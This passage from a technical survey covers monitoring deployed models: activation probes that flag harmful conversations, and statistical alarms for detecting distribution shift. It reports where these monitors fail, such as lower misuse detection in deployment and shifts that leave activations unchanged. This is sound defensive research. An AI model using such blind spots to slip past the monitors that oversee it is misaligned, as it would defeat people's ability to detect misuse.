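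They set thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless conversations in a validation set that mixed all these sources. On new conversations from the same mix, the rate was 0.98%, but the rates for individual sources were very different.

| Source | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated system | 92.1% | 0.21% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 1.32% |
| Gray Swan (vendor) | 77.0% | 1.75% |
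| Handshake (vendor) | 93.2% | 3.61% |

The probe caught 92% of misuse in the automated system's conversations but only 73% in deployment, so a developer who had tested only on the automated system's conversations would have overestimated how much it would catch. With the thresholds set for 5% false alarms, it caught 97.8% and 92.5% respectively, but flagged 6.9% of harmless deployment conversations. The probe had trained on many deployment conversations, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the gap. Misuse in deployment may be harder to recognize.

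The threshold can also be too strict for a new source. At the 1% setting, the probe flagged only 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate collection. The harmless conversations in the validation set were deliberately challenging, so ordinary coding sessions probably scored much lower.

This probe keeps a running summary that it updates at every token, instead of averaging. It still got worse at finding harmful passages as the preceding text grew longer, as did the other probes and language models in the comparison. Alfano and colleagues could not attribute the decline to length alone, because the longer conversations also had different content. Only 29 of them had more than 128,000 tokens before the passage in question.

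### Whether an alarm points to the right passage

A monitor that interrupts a conversation has to find the harmful part of it. Alfano and colleagues had language models divide each conversation into short passages and label each passage. They compared probes trained on these labels with probes trained on one label per conversation. They scored the probes with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that random guessing still gives 0.5.

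In one matched pair of probes, the one trained on passages scored 0.900 at identifying harmful requests, and the one trained on whole conversations scored 0.641. But the probe trained on whole conversations was slightly better at identifying which conversations contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. A probe can therefore do very well on whole conversations even if its score at a given point is a poor guide to whether the passage there is harmful.

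Training on passages didn't fully remove this problem. At the 5% setting, the final probe flagged 21.0% of the harmless passages in harmful conversations, compared with 0.80% of the passages in entirely harmless ones. The probe may have been responding partly to the surrounding conversation. However, when Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged passages, many seemed harmful, so some of these apparent errors are labeling mistakes.

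### Invented text and real customers

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses probes to detect personal information so that it doesn't pass private data to outside providers. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a set of notes from interviewing Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the probes could not be trained on real customers' personal information. They had to learn from synthetic text and then work on real messages in English and Japanese.

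Offline tests suggest this can work, at least for ranking. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic text to recognize high-stakes conversations, and their workshop abstract gives a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data. They also found errors that the average doesn't show. One probe rated a message about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency". Jokes about serious subjects lowered the score.

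*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compares two prompts that ask a language model to write training conversations for a probe. One gives only a definition of the concept and a contrasting example, while the other also describes the kinds of conversation on which the probe will be tested. The paper concludes that the amount of data a probe needs depends on how well the examples cover those kinds of conversation, not on how hard each kind is. If so, a developer needs to know what real conversations look like, even if none of them can be used for training.

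## Experiments on detecting that inputs have shifted

Developers know when they update a model, but its inputs can change without anyone noticing. A developer who can't predict those inputs can still check whether they resemble the training data. The stored means and covariances that become outdated under a shift are useful for this check because they record what inputs looked like before the shift.

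### Distance from the training data

The usual measure for a single input is the Mahalanobis distance between its activation h and the training mean μ:

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)].

Suppose an activation has two entries with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The formula becomes

d² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

The input (2, 2) is further from the mean than (1, −1) by ordinary distance, at 2.8 compared with 1.4. But (1, −1) is further by Mahalanobis distance, at 4.5 compared with 2.1, because the two entries usually rise together and (1, −1) breaks that pattern. If the training activations are normally distributed, about 12% of them have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 2), and one in 22,000 has a larger one than (1, −1). An alarm set at a Mahalanobis distance of 3.03 would flag 1% of the training inputs.

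In a concept whitening layer, this distance is, apart from the approximations in W, the length of the output, so a developer could set an alarm on that length.

A classifier's activations tend to form a cluster for each class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common way to detect shifted inputs from these clusters, which is to measure the distance from an input's activations to each class's mean and keep the smallest.

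### Tests on a batch of inputs

A small shift is easier to detect in a batch of inputs than in a single input. If all scores on a concept axis rise by 0.3 standard deviations, few individual scores will look unusual. But the average of 100 scores normally varies by only 0.1 standard deviations, so a rise of 0.3 stands out.

Two-sample tests estimate how likely a difference between two batches would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on one score at a time. It compares the shares of source and target scores below each value and takes the largest gap. The maximum mean discrepancy test works on whole activations and measures whether inputs resemble others in their own batch more than those in the other batch.

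Testing 112 concepts at the 5% level should produce five or six false alarms by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Large batches cause a different problem. With 10,000 inputs, even a shift of 0.03 standard deviations becomes statistically significant, although it would hardly affect any label.

### Alarms that name the changed concepts

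Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, ran such tests on the concept scores of a bottleneck model, so that an alarm would also indicate what had changed. They used two collections of computer-drawn shapes, in which they knew the size, position and other properties of every shape. To rank the concepts, they divided each one's test statistic tᵢ by the total:

concept shift score = tᵢ / Σ tₗ.

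For example, statistics of 0.3 for size, 0.1 for shape and 0.1 for position give scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Statistics ten times smaller would give the same scores, so the scores rank the concepts but don't measure how large the shift is.

When the sizes of the shapes changed, the concept-based test detected the change and ranked size first. When the shapes moved, it ranked the two position concepts first. Tests on the output of an ordinary shape classifier missed these changes or detected them only in some cases with large batches. Training a network to recognize shapes does little to make it keep information about their size.

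This design needs labelled examples of every concept. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) instead derives a direction for a concept from its name. As a demonstration, it compares photographs from ImageNet with those from ObjectNet, which were taken in people's homes. The ObjectNet photographs scored significantly higher on "indoors" (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test). The paper proposes keeping a bank of concepts and automatically flagging those whose scores shift.

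### Alarms based on sparse dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders provide a large set of directions without requiring a list of concepts. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) introduced an alarm called SAID in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained Top-K autoencoders on four layers of an image classifier, then stored the average feature scores for each class in each layer. For a new picture, SAID computes the cosine similarity between the picture's feature scores and the stored averages for its predicted class in each layer, then averages the similarities over the layers. A low average triggers the alarm.

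The classifiers had been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To test changed classes, Karmacharya and colleagues used eight datasets of pictures from outside those classes. For a vision transformer, the table lists the AUROC and then the share of unfamiliar pictures missed at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Mahalanobis distance | SAID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSB-Hard (classes close to ImageNet's) | 0.713 / 84.0% | 0.726 / 83.8% |
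| NINCO (classes close to ImageNet's) | 0.864 / 48.9% | 0.873 / 47.8% |
| iNaturalist | 0.960 / 20.7% | 0.964 / 15.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.923 / 30.6% | 0.929 / 26.9% |
| Textures | 0.893 / 39.3% | 0.953 / 20.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.938 / 13.6% | 0.986 / 3.5% |
| Small pictures of clothes | 0.934 / 17.6% | 0.982 / 6.2% |
| COVID-19 medical images | 0.926 / 27.0% | 0.981 / 7.7% |
| Average | 0.894 / 35.2% | 0.924 / 26.4% |

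SAID's advantage comes mostly from pictures that look nothing like ImageNet. On the first four datasets, its AUROC is only 0.004 to 0.013 higher, and on SSB-Hard both methods miss more than 80% of the unfamiliar pictures. With ResNet-50, an older network, SAID averaged 0.896, almost the same as the best competing method's 0.893.

The tests of changed appearance kept ImageNet's classes but used corrupted pictures, artistic renditions, and photographs taken under different lighting and camera conditions. SAID again had the highest average AUROC on both networks. Corrupted pictures were easiest to detect in earlier layers, and at the last layer they mostly overlapped with clean ones. A detector that uses only a layer near the output could therefore miss noise or blur. Whether the classes or the appearance changed doesn't fully explain which layer works best, since unfamiliar textures were also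 easy to detect in earlier layers and artistic renditions were easiest to detect at the last layer.

Other dictionary-based alarms have had a smaller or less consistent advantage. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) compares how a picture's activation is divided among the main features of its predicted class with the usual division for that class. Over five datasets, this method missed 41.0% of unfamiliar pictures, while Mahalanobis distance missed 44.4%. Their AUROCs were almost identical (0.873 and 0.872).

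Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, tested a way to detect unfamiliar medical images. They added the predicted class's concept directions to the activation and measured how much the class score changed, expecting a larger change for unfamiliar images. This method had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance on retinal scans (0.937 against 0.902) and tissue slides (0.953 against 0.935), but a lower one on endoscopy images (0.796 against 0.841). They attribute the endoscopy result to poorly learned concepts, since that dataset had only 800 training images per class.

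For language models, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combined reconstruction error with the use of rare features:

F = ‖h − ĥ‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ].

Here s is the median reconstruction error in training, zᵢ is the score of feature i, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which that feature was active. A feature active on 1% of training examples adds 4.6 per unit of score, and one active on half of them adds nothing.

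One experiment used a small model trained on children's stories without spelling mistakes. Putting a typo in every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30%. With typos in half the words, the mean of F rose from 527.9 to 568.7, but with typos in a fifth of the words, its values overlapped considerably with those for clean text. On the texts with typos in a fifth of the words, the absolute correlation between F and Mahalanobis distance was below 0.09, so the two measures respond to different things.

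### Alarms on harmless changes

An alarm that responds to any change will also respond to harmless changes. Suppose a monitor is right about English and French messages but wrong about slang, and the training mix was 50% English, 40% French and 10% slang. If the mix shifts to 10% English and 80% French, with slang still at 10%, the activations change a lot but the error rate stays at 10%. If English instead falls to 40% and slang rises to 20%, the activations change less, but the error rate doubles.

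Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *When to Trust a PFN*. They show that a shift changes accuracy only by changing the share of inputs the model gets wrong, while an alarm based on activations also responds to changes among inputs the model gets right. They compared 15 existing alarms on 14 shifts, using models that classify rows of a table. For pictures, each row contained an embedding. The table shows how often batches of 128 inputs triggered alarms set to a 5% false-alarm rate.

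| Alarm | Adult Income (accuracy rose 9.4 points) | Bank Marketing (fell 4.4) | Waterbirds (fell 11.6) | PACS (fell 27.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 95% | 18% | 100% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 0% | 98% | 46% | 100% |
| CALD with TabICL | 0% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

On the income data, 12 of the 15 existing alarms went off on practically every batch, even though the model had become more accurate.

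Nguyen and colleagues' own method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while still predicting labelled source examples correctly. If the model can easily do both, the new inputs probably differ from the source data, and CALD raises an alarm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also recommends alarms based on disagreement, because ordinary shift detectors react to harmless changes. CALD still reacted to harmless changes in the bank data. Its results may be somewhat optimistic because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data.

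In these experiments, harm means a loss of accuracy on the final task, so none of them tested whether an alarm would detect that a concept label had lost its meaning when accuracy had not dropped.

### Shifts that look familiar

The Mahalanobis alarm detected only 18% of the Waterbirds batches, where the usual pairing of bird and background had reversed. Maximum mean discrepancy detected all of them, so the activations contained evidence of the change.

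In some cases the activations contain no evidence of the shift. This can happen with the monitor that learned to detect threats by their capital letters. If the layer represents capitals and threats in separate entries, a lower-case threat resembles the input (1, −1) in the example above, and the distance is large. But if the layer represents only capitals, a lower-case threat has the same activation as an ordinary harmless message. If all threats then switch to lower case, all harmless messages switch to capitals, and both are equally common, the activations have the same distribution as before. No test on them can detect the change, even though the monitor now gets every message wrong.

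Li and colleagues found a similar failure in a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks. Mahalanobis distance separated pictures of dogs from those classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. On ImageNet models, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others.

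In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) found that detection became much worse as they increased the correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature in the training data. A concept label is also most likely to track something other than the concept it names when such correlations are strong.

The correct answer can change while the inputs stay the same. For example, a company might broaden its definition of a threat while its customers keep writing the same messages. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that detecting such a change requires labelled data.

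### Whether to believe the named concept

Concept-based alarms rely on concept detectors, which a shift can damage. If rain on a camera lens lowers every "wing" score, the alarm will report fewer wings even though the birds haven't changed.

A frozen concept detector applies the same calculation to every input, so if the distribution of its scores changes, the inputs must have changed too, whatever the detector actually measures. The concept's name needs to be accurate only if the alarm is used to explain what changed. In Wijaya and colleagues' experiment, the rotation detector was correct only 52% of the time even on unshifted pictures, partly because some rotations of a square look identical. An alarm that named rotation would therefore be weak evidence that the shapes had turned.

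A damaged detector can also hide which concept changed. For example, two of the bottleneck models that Bader and colleagues tested could predict mostly blue crowns for a batch of blue jays with yellow crowns. Similarly, Oh and colleagues found that unfamiliar pictures partly activated a sparse dictionary's main features for whichever class the network mistook them for. MixCEM's entropy gating is also vulnerable to confident errors.

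Karmacharya and colleagues measured how well feature names fit the shifted pictures they are supposed to explain. They had a vision-language model, GPT-5.5, name each feature from the training pictures that activated it most, then judge whether the names of the active features suited a new picture. The names fitted pictures with changed classes or appearance less well than familiar ones, especially in later layers. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the same model named the features and judged the names, and it may have trouble with corrupted pictures.

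Suresh and colleagues avoid the circularity because their score doesn't require any feature to have a meaningful name. The score only measures how unusual a text is, so a person would have to read the text to find out why.

### Labelled spot checks

Having a person label some of the new inputs provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's activations. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few such labels with many cheaper ones from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

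(error on unlabelled inputs, judged by the other model) + (true error on labelled inputs − error on the same inputs, judged by the other model).

Suppose the other model's labels imply an error rate of 6% on the unlabelled inputs. On the inputs that a person labelled, the true rate is 10% and the other model's labels imply 7%. The estimate is then 6 + (10 − 7) = 9%. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the other model is poor, though a better model makes the estimate more precise.

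The method raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. It limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, without assuming anything about how the inputs change.

Zhang and colleagues used one human-provided label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. When they gradually added noise to pictures, the error passed the limit at step 600. Their alarm went off at about step 760, and an alarm using only the labelled inputs went off at about step 800. An alarm without any labels did not go off during the experiment. In a test with a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms with labels went off at about steps 500 and 530.

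Most of the benefit therefore came from the true labels, and the extra unlabelled inputs saved 30 or 40 steps. These delays also depend on a lenient setting that allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Detection would take longer under a stricter limit.

Spot checks can also help a developer choose between frozen and recomputed statistics. In the earlier example of two shifts with the same mean and standard deviation, a person who labels ten random inputs would find the concept in about nine if it had become more common, and in about one if only the raw scores had changed.

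A developer can rule out frequent errors in a label by checking it on a modest number of random inputs. If the label is right on all 59 inputs in a sample, its error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the error rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 inputs, again with no errors.

Random checks are a poor reference test when the cases that would reveal an error are rare. If one message in 1,000 is a threat and one threat in 200 is in lower case, a person would have to read about 200,000 messages to find one lower-case threat. A developer can find revealing cases more often by selecting inputs on which two probes for the same concept disagree. A low covariance-weighted similarity between the probes would show that such inputs are common. The error rate on the selected inputs would be higher than the overall rate, so the developer would still need a random sample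 to estimate the overall rate.
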